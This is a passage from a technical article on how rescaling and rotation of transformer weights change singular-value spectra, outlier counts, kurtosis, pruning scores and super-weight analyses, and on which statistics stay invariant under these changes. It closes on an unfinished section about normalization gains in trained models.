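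The spectra may also not follow a power law. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested image classifiers with the Hill estimator, which averages local slopes of the cumulative distribution on a log-log plot. A power law would produce a flat stretch in the estimate, but they found none in most of the networks they examined, and significance tests of the power-law fits led to the same conclusion. The exponent is therefore often a poor description of the spectrum, and even a good fit can depend on the choice of scaling.

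### An outlier singular value from pure noise

Rescaling can also produce an outlier singular value in a matrix that has learned nothing. Start with an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, and multiply one column by s > 1, as folding a large gain would do. The new column has the same distribution as an ordinary column plus an independent Gaussian column of standard deviation σ√(s² − 1). That second column, alone in an otherwise empty matrix, has a single nonzero singular value of about

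θ = σ√n · √(s² − 1)

The threshold result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi now applies. One singular value leaves the random range when θ exceeds σ√n, which means when s exceeds √2, and it settles at θ + σ²n/θ. For s = 3 this is

(2.83 + 0.35) σ√n = 3.18 σ√n

while the range ends at 2σ√n. In the 4096 × 4096 example with σ = 0.02, the top singular value rises from 2.56 to 4.07. The stable rank drops from about 1,024 to about 405, although only one column in 4,096 has changed.

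Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, derived this threshold for complex Gaussian entries. They studied when a variable with unusually high variance can be detected in the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix. A scaled input channel corresponds to that variable. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, established the limits for matrices of any shape with real or complex entries, without assuming the entries are Gaussian.

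For a matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns, let c = d_in/d_out. The scaled column produces an outlier when

s > √(1 + √c)

and the outlier lies at

σ√d_out · s · √(1 + c/(s² − 1))

The random range ends at σ√d_out · (1 + √c). Applied to noise matrices with the shapes found in Llama-3-8B, and in units of σ√d_out, the formulas give:

| Shape (rows × columns) | Smallest factor that gives an outlier | Top of the random range | Top singular value for s = 3 |
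|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_O, 4,096 × 4,096 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.18 |
| W_K and W_V, 1,024 × 4,096 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| W_gate and W_up, 14,336 × 4,096 | 1.24 | 1.53 | 3.05 |
| W_down, 4,096 × 14,336 | 1.69 | 2.87 | 3.60 |

Suppose one gain in the vector shared by W_Q, W_K and W_V is 1.6 times as large as all the others. If the three matrices were random noise, folding the vector into them would create an outlier singular value in W_Q but not in W_K or W_V, only because their shapes differ.

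If the matrix has more rows than columns, shrinking a column can also move a singular value out of the range. When the factor s is below √(1 − √c), one singular value falls below the bottom of the range. This limit is 0.68 for the shape of W_gate. If the matrix has at least as many columns as rows, shrinking a few columns leaves both ends of the range unchanged.

These are limits for large matrices, but they are also accurate at modest sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated a case equivalent to 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with three columns scaled by 0.32, 1.73 and 2. The predicted outliers are at 0.211, 1.936 and 2.160. The simulation with Gaussian entries gave 0.209, 1.945 and 2.143, and the one with entries of ±1 was about as close to the predictions.

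In a trained model all the gains differ somewhat, which changes the whole range of singular values that noise produces. Suppose half the columns of a square noise matrix are three times as large as the other half. The general equation that Baik and Silverstein use puts the top of the range about 16 percent above its value for a random matrix with equally scaled columns and the same overall variance. A continuous stretch of singular values then lies beyond the expected edge, rather than a single isolated outlier.

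### Where the singular vectors point

The outlier's input-side singular vector leans toward the axis of the scaled channel. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, give the squared cosine of the angle between them as

(1 − c/(s² − 1)²) / (1 + c/(s² − 1))

above the threshold and zero below it. They state it for c up to 1, and the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi lead to the same expression for wider matrices. In a square matrix, the scaled channel has 20 percent of the vector's squared length at s = 1.5, 67 percent at s = 2 and 87.5 percent at s = 3. Below √2 the top singular vector is no more aligned with that channel than with any other, even though the column may be visibly larger than its neighbours.

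The output-side singular vector closely follows the scaled column, with a squared cosine of 0.984 for s = 3 in the square case. The column is noise, so the output direction has no meaning. A singular vector concentrated on one input channel is therefore a reason to suspect a scaling effect, but not proof, since training could also make a model rely strongly on one channel.

### Outliers as evidence of learning

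This complicates Staats and colleagues' inference from outlier singular values to learned features. They compute the range expected from randomness using each matrix's overall variance, but noise with uneven column scales would also produce singular values outside that range.

Their supporting evidence is that outlying singular vectors align with the main directions of variation in the activations. This evidence has the same weakness. Suppose rescaling makes one channel's activations large and its column of weights small. The large activations pull a main direction of variation toward that channel's axis. If the matrix has more rows than columns, the small column can create an unusually small singular value whose singular vector points along the same axis. The two directions then align even though the weights are noise apart from one scale factor.

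Staats and colleagues did find low outliers with such alignment in Llama's gate and up matrices, whose shape allows them to arise from shrinking a few columns. They also found them in its key and value matrices, where shrinking a few columns cannot produce them, though a broad spread of column scales could. Their removal experiments are stronger evidence of learning. In BERT and Pythia, deleting singular values outside the random range did the most damage to the models' predictions, and that damage depends on the function the model computes. Rescaling can still change which directions fall outside that range.

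Another test, used by Thamm and colleagues, checks whether the entries of a singular vector look Gaussian, as they should for a random matrix. They interpret a departure from that as a sign of stored information. The vector produced by a tripled noise column also fails this test, because one entry holds 87.5 percent of the squared length and the others are left at about a third of their expected size. The networks Thamm and colleagues study have no normalization gains, but their fully connected ReLU layers allow the neuron-by-neuron rescaling described earlier. Thamm and colleagues caution that a spectrum matching the random prediction does not rule out learning. A mismatch does not establish learning either, since rescaling can produce one.

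The estimate of the noise level matters just as much. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outlier singular values in the attention matrices of 11 pretrained transformers, using a method with no step for folding the gains. They estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + (longer side / shorter side). For a square matrix of pure noise, this is about a third of the correct value. With this estimate, the standard formula for the edge would classify about 31 percent of the noise singular values as outliers, or about 13 percent for a noise matrix with the shape of W_K and W_V in Llama-3-8B.

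| Matrix in Llama-3-8B | Outliers expected from pure noise with this estimate | Average number reported per layer |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | about 1,290 | 1,535 |
| W_O | about 1,290 | 1,490 |
| W_K | about 140 | 341 |
| W_V | about 140 | 219 |

Most of the reported contrast between query and value matrices could thus come from their shapes. When Dewage and colleagues set all the outlier singular values in Mistral-7B to zero, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, fell from 81 to 26 percent, near chance. But those outliers were the largest third of all the singular values in the attention matrices. The comparison runs zeroed similar numbers of smaller singular values, which removed much less of each matrix.

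### Spreading magnitude and transferring it

Each output of a linear layer is a sum of products w_ij · x_j. Rescaling preserves every product, so a channel's weights can shrink only if its activations grow. Rotation preserves only the sum, so it can reduce the largest entries of the weights and of the activations at the same time.

| | Rescaling: WS and S⁻¹x | Rotation: WQᵀ and Qx |
|---|---|---|
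| Each product w_ij · x_j | Same | Different; only the sum over j is the same |
| Length of column j of W | Multiplied by s_j | Mixed with the other columns |
| Length of each row of W | Changes | Same |
| Singular values of W | Change, within the bound | Same |
| Length of the input vector | Changes | Same |
| Zero entries of W | Stay zero | Usually become nonzero |

The usual choice of rotation is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, 1/√d for d channels. Q in the opening example is the two-channel case. With 4,096 channels, a row with one nonzero weight becomes a row of 4,096 weights, each 1/64 as large. A Hadamard matrix can also concentrate an even row into one large entry, as Q did when it turned (1, 1) into (1.41, 0). Flipping the signs of randomly chosen channels first makes this unlikely in a large matrix. Jokar reports that a randomized rotation lowers the worst-case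 crest factor of a vector from order √d to order √(log d).

In the noise matrix with one tripled column, a random rotation spreads that column over all 4,096 channels and raises the variance of a typical entry by only about 0.2 percent. This removes the large entries but leaves the top singular value at 3.18σ√n. Its singular vector no longer points along any one channel, so it no longer identifies the tripled column. Dividing the column by 3 instead removes both the large entries and the outlier singular value, but makes the activations in that channel three times as large.

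Rotation also cannot equalize the variance of the activations along their main directions, because it turns those directions without changing the variance along them. Jokar describes one model of shared-scale rounding in which the best transform includes an adjustment fitted to the data that no rotation can provide.

### Fold first, then rotate

Scaling and rotation do not commute, so their order matters when a model uses both. Suppose the gain is γ = (3, 1), with W and Q as in the opening example. The original layer multiplies the normalized vector (1, 0) by the gain to get (3, 0), which W maps to (3, 3).

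Folding γ into W first gives W diag(γ). Rotating this matrix gives the last matrix in the opening table, with rows (2.83, 1.41) and (1.41, 2.83). The rotated input is (0.71, 0.71), and the output is still (3, 3).

If the rotation comes first and the gain stays where it was, the gain turns the input (0.71, 0.71) into (2.12, 0.71). The rotated W, with 1.41 on the diagonal, then gives (3, 1), which is wrong. The factor of 3 should scale the first original channel, but here it scales an equal mixture of both channels. Folding the gain into the weights after the rotation produces the same error.

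After folding and rotating, one can still add new gains by dividing the rotated channels by new factors D and multiplying the columns of the next matrices by D, which gives W diag(γ) Qᵀ D. The output stays the same, but the singular values change again. Folding the new gains back into the weights removes D and restores the singular values of W diag(γ) for any rotation Q.

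## Which weight statistics rescaling leaves unchanged

However one divides a factor between the gain and the columns of W, the singular values of W diag(γ) stay the same, while those of W alone change. Whether a statistic is invariant therefore depends on which changes one allows. Three classes matter here:

- *Column rescaling.* W becomes WS and its input x becomes S⁻¹x. All seven matrices of a block allow it, and so does the output head.
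- *Row and column rescaling.* W becomes DWS, where D is another positive diagonal matrix and a partner matrix absorbs D⁻¹. The query, key, value and up matrices allow it.
- *Rotation of the residual stream after folding.* Every matrix that reads the stream becomes WGᵀ and every matrix that writes to it becomes GW, where G is orthogonal.

In the table, W is a matrix that reads the stream and H is the average of xxᵀ over a set of sample inputs.

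| Statistic | Column rescaling | Row and column rescaling | Rotation after folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entry, kurtosis of all entries | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Frobenius norm, spectral norm | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Stable rank, effective rank, tail exponent, number of outlier singular values | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Angles between input-side singular vectors of two matrices | Changes | Changes | Same |
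| Rank | Same | Same | Same |
| Signs and zeros | Same | Same | Changes |
| Ratios within a column | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Cross-ratios | Same | Same | Changes |
| Entries of an attention head's folded products | Same | Same | Changes |
| Singular values of those products | Same | Same | Same |
| Query column norm ÷ key column norm | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Length of an MLP neuron's folded up row × length of its down column | Same | Same | Same |
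| Largest activation × largest weight in a channel | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Weight × size of its channel's activations; pruning score | Same | Order within a row stays | Changes |
| Singular values of WH^(1/2) | Same | Changes | Same |
| Weight × gradient | Same | Same | Changes |

Rescaling can multiply the entire residual stream by a common factor, so sizes that involve W_O or W_down are invariant only up to one number for the whole model.

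### Statistics that change

A statistic is ruled out if rescaling changes it for even one matrix. Tripling the first column of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) raises its largest entry, Frobenius norm and spectral norm, and lowers its stable rank. It also lowers the *effective rank*, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values normalized to sum to 1, from 2 to 1.75. Rescaling the columns of an orthogonal matrix can give it any positive singular values, which rules out tail exponents. Outlier counts are ruled out because tripling one column of the noise matrix changes its count.

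That leaves kurtosis and angles. Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the entries divided by the square of their mean square, and researchers use it to judge how heavy the tails of a set of weights are. For Gaussian noise it is 3. If column j of the noise has scale s_j, the kurtosis of the whole matrix is

3 · mean(s⁴) / (mean(s²))²

If half the columns of a Gaussian weight matrix are three times as large as the rest, the kurtosis of all the entries together is 4.92 instead of the Gaussian value of 3, although each column is still Gaussian. Folding an uneven gain vector into the weights can therefore make ordinary weights look heavy-tailed.

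The singular vectors of one matrix are always perpendicular, so the informative angles are those between the singular vectors of two matrices, and rescaling can change them. Suppose a query matrix responds only to the direction (1, 1) and a value matrix only to the perpendicular direction (1, −1). Dividing the shared gain of channel 1 by 3, and multiplying that channel's weights in both matrices by 3 to compensate, turns these directions into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37 degrees apart. The output is unchanged, but someone comparing singular vectors would now conclude that the two matrices respond to much the same information.

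*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) makes a missing invariance of this kind its objection to metrics computed without data.

### Signs, ratios and cross-ratios

Column rescaling multiplies every entry of column j by the same s_j, which cancels from the ratio w_ij/w_kj. Any description of a column that ignores its overall length is therefore invariant, for example its own kurtosis, its crest factor or its cosine with another column. Row factors do not cancel from these quantities, but they do cancel from the *cross-ratio*

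w_ij w_kl / (w_il w_kj)

because d_i, d_k, s_j and s_l each occur once in the numerator and once in the denominator. In the 2 × 2 example the cross-ratio is −1 both before and after the first column is tripled.

Positive factors also leave signs and zeros unchanged. Folding in a negative gain is outside this class. If no entry is zero, anything that two-sided rescaling leaves unchanged is a function of the signs and cross-ratios. To prove this, suppose W and W′ have the same signs and cross-ratios, and let t_ij = w′_ij/w_ij, which is positive because the signs match. Equal cross-ratios give t_ij t_11 = t_i1 t_1j, so t_ij is a row factor times a column factor. W′ is therefore a rescaled version of W, and every invariant has the same value on both.

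Rescaling the rows and columns of an m × n matrix leaves its (m − 1)(n − 1) independent cross-ratios unchanged. W_up in Llama-3-8B has 58.7 million entries, and rescaling can vary only 18,431 independent numbers, or 0.03 percent of that total, so nearly all the information in the matrix is invariant. Norms, largest entries and spectra still change under rescaling because they depend heavily on the row and column scales.

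The rank never changes, since all three classes multiply W by invertible matrices. It is rarely useful, because a random matrix almost surely has full rank. Software usually reports a numerical rank, which counts the singular values above some threshold, and rescaling can move singular values across it.

W_gate (with SiLU) and the output head avoid most of these problems. Their rows can't be rescaled without changing the function, so once the gain is folded in, rescaling leaves every entry of the folded matrix unchanged. Rotation also leaves its singular values unchanged. The case for reading ordinary spectra as facts about the function is therefore strongest for these two matrices.

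### Products of matrices

Let n_t be the normalized vector of token t before the gain acts. An attention head adds Σ a_t W_O W_V diag(γ) n_t to the stream. Making all the allowed changes at once gives

(W_O D⁻¹)(D W_V S) diag(S⁻¹γ) = W_O W_V diag(γ)

so this folded product is invariant entry by entry. So is diag(γ) W_Qᵀ W_K diag(γ), which determines the attention scores in a model without rotary embeddings, because the keys take D⁻¹ where the queries take D.

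Kim identifies the query-key and value-output products as the invariant objects of a head, and notes that circuit-level descriptions of attention already use them. Anything computed from only one of the two factors therefore describes the head's parameterization. Kim's products omit the normalization gain, so they are invariant only while the gain is fixed. Moving a diagonal factor S between the gain and the weights changes W_Qᵀ W_K to S W_Qᵀ W_K S, but leaves diag(γ) W_Qᵀ W_K diag(γ) unchanged.

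Rotary embeddings complicate the query-key product. The score between tokens at distance t depends on

diag(γ) W_Qᵀ R_t W_K diag(γ)

where R_t rotates each pair of entries by its angle for that distance. This matrix is invariant for every t, because the allowed row factors are equal within a pair and so commute with R_t. But there is now one matrix per distance, and the plain product is only the one for t = 0, when a token attends to itself. A single summary that covers all distances is, for each rotary pair, the Frobenius norm of its two folded query rows times that of its two folded key rows. With query-key normalization no fixed product exists, since each score also depends on the lengths of the query and key.

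Rotating the stream by G turns either kind of product M into GMGᵀ, which has the same singular values. Computing these values also takes little compute. In Llama-3-8B, a head's product is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank at most 128, so a QR decomposition of each factor reduces the calculation to a 128 × 128 matrix. For a LayerNorm model, the columns of W_O need centring first.

The ratio of column j's length in W_Q to its length in W_K is a weaker invariant. Changing the shared gain multiplies both lengths by s_j, so the ratio shows whether queries or keys depend more on channel j, regardless of the gain. Multiplying all of a head's query rows by c and dividing its key rows by c multiplies every such ratio by c², which preserves their relative sizes. Using different factors for different rotary pairs changes the relative sizes too.

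In the MLP, the corresponding quantity for neuron j is

‖row j of W_up diag(γ)‖ · ‖column j of W_down‖

The up-down factor cancels from the product of the two partner norms, and folding the gain into the weights removes the dependence on the gain. Duersch and colleagues prove that the geometric mean of the two norms, with a penalty weight on each, is invariant, and they use it to decide which channels to remove during training. They also found that an invariant can be bad to optimize. A penalty on the product of the norms doesn't stop one from shrinking while the other grows, and it amplifies any imbalance between them, so they penalize the two norms separately. When the pair is rescaled to minimize the total penalty, the two penalties are equal, and each equals the geometric mean.

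### Statistics that use activations

Let a_j be the largest |x_j| over a set of inputs and b_j the largest |w_ij| in column j. Column rescaling turns them into a_j/s_j and s_j b_j, so their product doesn't change. In the earlier example with x = (100, 1), the product for channel 1 was 100 · 0.3 = 30 before rescaling and 10 · 3 = 30 after.

Because of this conservation law, migration can never bring the larger of the two maxima below √(a_j b_j), which is 5.5 for channel 1 and 1.4 for channel 2. If a rescaling makes all the activation maxima equal, the weight maxima of channels 1 and 2 must differ by a factor of 15. When several matrices share an input, b_j is the largest weight in column j of any of them.

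Pruning methods often rank weights for removal by |w_ij| · ‖x_j‖, where ‖x_j‖ is the Euclidean norm of channel j's activations over the sample. The factor s_j cancels from this score but not from |w_ij| alone. *Super-Tuning* (2026) uses the score to choose which weights to fine-tune, with plain magnitude as a baseline.

The row factor d_i multiplies every score in row i, so it preserves the order within the row but changes comparisons between rows. Pruning software often selects weights separately within each row, so its choices don't change under either kind of rescaling. *Super-Tuning* ranks all the weights of a layer together, so its choices in a matrix such as W_up can depend on how a checkpoint divides a neuron's scale between W_up and W_down.

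Jokar derives a score that also takes account of correlations between channels. Suppose one weight must become zero, and the rest of its row may change to keep the layer's output on the sample as close as possible to the original. The smallest achievable mean squared error is

w_ij² / [H⁻¹]_jj

Rescaling turns H into S⁻¹HS⁻¹ and H⁻¹ into SH⁻¹S, so s_j² multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the score and cancels. This is expected, because the score is the size of a change in the output, which rescaling preserves. In practice the invariance is only approximate, because software adds a small constant to the diagonal of H before inverting it, and this constant is the same for every channel regardless of the channel's scale. In one implementation that Jokar describes, the constant is 1 percent of the mean diagonal entry.

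The matrix H also yields an invariant spectrum. The squared singular values of WH^(1/2) are the eigenvalues of WHWᵀ, and

(WS)(S⁻¹HS⁻¹)(WS)ᵀ = WHWᵀ

This is the average of yyᵀ, so the singular values measure the size of the layer's output along its main directions. The proof works for any invertible change of input coordinates, including rotations. In the opening 2 × 2 example, suppose the channels are uncorrelated with mean square 1. Rescaling that triples the first column of W also reduces the mean square of channel 1 to 1/9, so both data-weighted singular values stay at √2.

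Methods that compress a matrix by lowering its rank have adopted this spectrum. Deleting the smallest singular values of W itself gives results that depend on the rescaling. In the 2 × 2 example, a rank-one approximation keeps channel 1 if the first column has been tripled and channel 2 if the second has. *SVD-LLM* (2024) deletes the smallest data-weighted singular values instead. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) gives a short derivation of why this works. Put the sample inputs in the columns of X and factor XXᵀ as LLᵀ. Then L⁻¹X has orthonormal rows, and for any replacement W′

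‖WX − W′X‖ = ‖WL − W′L‖

in the Frobenius norm. The error in the output is thus the square root of the sum of the squares of the deleted singular values of WL. These are the singular values of WH^(1/2) up to a constant that depends on the number of inputs.

The data-weighted spectrum is invariant under rescaling, but it is an incomplete guide to importance. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) proves the same relation but argues that the error in one layer's output does not directly measure the rise in the model's loss. The spectrum also depends on the data as well as the weights. If W is pure noise and H has a few very large eigenvalues, WH^(1/2) will have outlier singular values even though W contains nothing learned. A fair baseline is noise multiplied by the same H^(1/2), and the Marchenko–Pastur range is usually wrong for that product.

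The product of a weight and its gradient is unchanged when rows or columns are rescaled. If w_ij is multiplied by c, then ∂L/∂w_ij is divided by c, by the chain rule, where L is the model's loss. The product w_ij · ∂L/∂w_ij estimates, to first order and with the sign reversed, how much the loss changes when the weight is set to zero. The sum of these products over row j of W_up always equals the sum over column j of W_down, because scaling the row up and the column down by the same factor leaves L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to that factor is zero. Kim uses a coarser version, the norm of a whole block times the norm of its gradient, which is invariant when one factor applies to the whole block but not when each column has its own.

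### Super weights

Super weights, single weights whose removal can break a model, are a good test case. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and raised perplexity only to 6.08. Most models they examined had at most three super weights, always in down matrices and mostly in early blocks.

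The Llama-7B super weight connects channel 7003 inside the MLP to channel 3968 of the residual stream. Dividing column 7003 of W_down by 1,000 and multiplying row 7003 of W_up by 1,000 makes the super weight 1,000 times smaller without changing the model's output. It would then no longer stand out in a ranking by magnitude, but zeroing it would do the same damage, because the order of zeroing and rescaling doesn't affect the resulting weights. AWQ, a quantization method that enlarges some weight channels before rounding, rescales in the opposite direction. Yu and colleagues found that it multiplies this weight by 12.

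The effect of zeroing a fixed set of weights, or of multiplying them by fixed numbers, is thus invariant under rescaling. The choice of weights may not be. Yu and colleagues look for a spike in one input channel k of a down matrix and a spike in one output channel j, which together give the position of the super weight, because

y_j ≈ w_jk x_k

Rescaling leaves the output spike and the product w_jk x_k unchanged, but it can change the input spike, and shrinking row k of W_up would hide the input spike. Ranking the products w_jk x_k for the spiking output channel would find the same weight in every rescaled version.

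That product accounts for most of the spike, since removing the super weight from Llama-7B shrinks the huge activation by 75 percent. Restoring the activation but not the weight recovers only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

The removal experiments of Subramanian and colleagues also suggest that a weight's magnitude is a poor guide to its importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach 1.20, against 0.83 in OLMo-1B, and removing them was harmless. But they removed super weights from one group of five models and the largest weights from another, and the second group may have super weights that a ranking by size missed. The comparison within Llama-7B is more reliable because it involves only one model. In OLMo-1B, they also found that the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples, so the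 positions do not depend on the prompt.

Their training experiment is harder to interpret. Updating only 4,096 super-weight positions in OLMo-1B reduced accuracy on a science quiz from 60.7 to 26.3 percent, close to chance. Updating 4,096 random positions in the same down matrices raised it to 64.2 percent. The optimizer, AdamW, takes steps whose size depends little on the gradient's magnitude, so the same step changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. Rescaling the model first could therefore change the outcome, although it would not affect the zeroing experiments.

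A spike can arise without an unusually large weight. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) examines a model whose MLP has no gate. The largest down-matrix weight in the layers that produce spikes is 2.299, below the 2.858 found elsewhere in the model. The spikes seem to arise because a few tokens' vectors align with particular rows of the up matrix.

For gated models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give a formula that already has the right invariance. They observe that for the tokens with spikes in Llama-2-7B, SiLU passes its input through almost unchanged. Output channel k of the MLP is then approximately nᵀU_k n, with

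U_k = Σ_i w_ki g_i u_iᵀ

where w_ki is an entry of W_down, and g_i and u_i are row i of the folded gate and up matrices, written as columns. The factor that up and down can trade cancels from each term. The norm of U_k is exceptionally large for exactly the channels that spike, and only in the blocks that create the spikes or cancel them again. For those channels a single eigenvalue of the symmetric part of U_k dominates, so a token spikes when its vector lines up with one particular direction.

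Sun and colleagues also find large entries in W_down for these channels, and nearly parallel gate and up rows. Rescaling could remove the large entries, but the rows would stay nearly parallel.

Rotation changes more than rescaling does. After folding, a Hadamard rotation spreads a super weight over its whole column, so no single entry is critical any longer, though the column as a whole still is. Whether a single weight can break the model therefore depends on the axes. By Sweeney's theorem, the original axes are not arbitrary while the gains are explicit.

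### Choosing one version to measure

A complete list of invariants can be too long to use. For ReLU networks, Lebeurrier and colleagues use the products of weights along every path to the output. The one-neuron network u · ReLU(vx + w) has two such products, uv and uw, which determine the function when combined with the sign of u. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has about 10⁵³ of them. Measuring a canonical form, a single rescaled version of the network, avoids the list but requires a rule for picking that version. Several natural rules, such as choosing the smallest weights or the smallest gradients, pick the same version in Lebeurrier and colleagues' toy examples but not in larger networks.

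Four forms are practical for transformers:

| Form | Rule | Scales it fixes | Scales it leaves free | Needs data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded gains | Every gain is 1 | Columns that read a normalized vector | Rows traded with a partner | No |
| Unit columns | Every such column has length 1, and the gain takes up the rest | Columns that read a normalized vector | Rows traded with a partner | No |
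| Balanced pairs | Partner rows and columns have equal length | Rows traded with a partner | Columns traded with a gain | No |
| Data-weighted | WH^(1/2) replaces W | Columns of every matrix | Rows traded with a partner | Yes |

Scaling each column to length 1 removes column scale from the spectrum, because the squared singular values are then the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines between columns. When several matrices share a gain, one stacks them and scales each joint column to length 1. The drawback is that a channel the layer barely uses gets a column as long as any other, and if that column was mostly noise, the noise now affects the spectrum as much as any other column does. The gain still contains the information about how strongly the layer weights each channel, so anyone who uses this form has to report the gain as well.

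To balance two partners A and B, Kim multiplies B by √(‖A‖/‖B‖) and divides A by the same number. Norms of 4 and 1 both become 2, and every rescaled version of the pair leads to the same result. For whole attention heads in eight public language and vision checkpoints, Kim found factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Balancing therefore makes little difference for those heads, but the factors for single channels could fall outside this range. When a matrix has free scales on both rows and columns, balancing one side disturbs the other, so Duersch and colleagues repeat the procedure until the scales stop changing.

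Folding before balancing avoids the repetition, because each matrix then has at most one free side. Together, the two steps fix all of the roughly 774,000 channel factors in Llama-3-8B. The spectrum of W_V is still not meaningful, because an invertible matrix can mix a head's value channels without changing the output. For values and outputs, it is better to measure the folded product.

The main argument for folding is that it gives every input the same length. Sun and colleagues write RMSNorm without its gain as √d · h/‖h‖, so each folded matrix receives vectors of length √d, apart from the effect of the small constant ε. With 4,096 channels that length is 64, and the matrix's output can be at most 64 times its largest singular value. Without folding, the inputs lie on a stretched sphere whose shape depends on the gain, and the largest singular value may belong to a direction in which inputs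 are always short. Folding also needs no data and prepares the model for rotation. OLMo needs no folding because its normalization layers have no learned gains, and Yu and colleagues point out that this leaves SmoothQuant nowhere to put its factors. The equal-length argument does not extend to W_O and W_down, whose inputs have no fixed length.

One argument against folding is that inputs of equal length can still be very uneven across channels. Sun and colleagues report that tokens with massive activations become sparse, nearly constant vectors after normalization, so they occupy a tiny part of the sphere. Suppose one of the 4,096 normalized channels has the value 32 for some token. That channel accounts for a quarter of the squared length, and the others have a mean square of 0.75. If its folded column is half as long as the others, the channel looks unimportant in the weights. Yet the squared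 length of its contribution to the output is about 340 times that of an ordinary channel (a ratio of 256 to 0.75).

Multiplying each folded column by the root-mean-square value of its normalized channel corrects for this and remains invariant under column rescaling. Multiplying by the full matrix H^(1/2) instead also accounts for correlations between channels. Both weightings depend on the sample, so two researchers who use different texts can get different spectra for the same model. Folding alone is better for studying what a matrix could do with any input, while data weighting is better for studying what it does on real text, despite its dependence on the sample.

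## Normalization gains in trained models and in training experiments

Training determines which of a large family of equivalent models we get. Published measurements of normalization gains range from 0.004 to about 300. Some researchers attribute activation outliers to large gains, while others have found very small gains where the outliers are.

### Gains that amplify and gains that suppress

In BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentiment, Wei and colleagues found that the LayerNorm gain and the LayerNorm output both have a sharp peak at channel 308. The bias can't explain the output peak, because the bias stays between about 0 and 3 while the output reaches −60. Dividing out the gain leaves much weaker outliers. For the LayerNorm after attention, 6-bit rounding did less damage without the gain in all 12 blocks. Wei and colleagues conclude that the gain amplifies outliers.

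The LayerNorm gain doesn't create all of the outliers. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) examined the MLP outputs of blocks 10 and 11, before the next LayerNorm, in a BERT model fine-tuned on another task. They counted values more than six standard deviations from the mean as outliers and found them in only seven channels, including channel 308. Most were in channels 180 and 720. More than 97 percent of the outliers coincided with separators, full stops and commas.

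BERT is a post-norm model, so its gains also scale the shortcut. A large gain at channel 308 therefore makes that channel large in the residual stream, and within BERT's architecture this is a property of the function the model computes.

The opposite pattern appears in pre-norm models. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a channel a *residual sink* if it is large for nearly every token. They found residual sinks in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, and measured the gains in models they trained themselves. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, the sink was channel 304. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain of channel 304 differed from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004.

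Qiu and colleagues plot the gains, but a gain of 0.004 doesn't prove that the channel contributes little, because its columns in the next matrices could be 250 times as long as the others. The length of the folded column, which is the gain times the column length, would show whether the channel contributes little.

### How a suppressed outlier shrinks the other channels

An outlier with a tiny gain can still have a large effect, because RMSNorm divides every channel by the same number:

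x_j = γ_j h_j / rms(h)

If a token has 2,048 channels, the width of Qiu and colleagues' models, and all have size 1 and gain 1 except one outlier with size 100 and gain 0.004, then rms(h) is 2.43. The ordinary channels come out at 0.41 instead of 1, and the outlier comes out at 100 / 2.43 · 0.004 = 0.16. If the outlier grows to 200, its own output rises only to 0.18, but the ordinary channels shrink to 0.22, so this one channel controls the scale of all the others in the token.

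Qiu and colleagues prove a general bound. Suppose the outlier holds a fraction r² of the squared length of h, the largest gain is g, and the outlier's gain is at most εg. Then

rms(x) ≤ g · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

In the example r² is 0.83, so the bound is 0.41.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models need this control by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. Capping activations at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970, and capping them at 100 made training diverge. When they added a gate that lets the model scale attention outputs directly, training did not diverge even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by 0.003. Replacing normalization with a function that treats each channel separately cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss to 2.216. Because this replacement also removed every other benefit of normalization, the capping runs are better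 evidence. They suggest that most of the instability comes from attention and that residual sinks contribute a little. The 0.003 difference is small enough that the runs should be repeated.

Another of their experiments puts a learned vector λ in front of the normalization:

x = γ ⊙ (λ ⊙ h) / rms(λ ⊙ h)

If every normalization has such a vector, the residual stream can be rescaled channel by channel. Multiplying channel j of the stream by d_j and dividing entry j of each λ by d_j leaves λ ⊙ h, and hence the denominator, unchanged, so the size of a stream channel no longer has a fixed functional meaning. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the persistent outlier disappeared from the stream and the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988. The outlier had moved into the parameters at channel 1326, where λ reached 7.19 and the ordinary gain was 0.06.

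When Qiu and colleagues instead added a small gate after each normalization to scale every channel according to the token, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73. The extreme gains disappeared along with the sinks. This supports their interpretation of the small gains as suppression, because the runs differed in architecture rather than in training recipe.

### Gain sizes across model families

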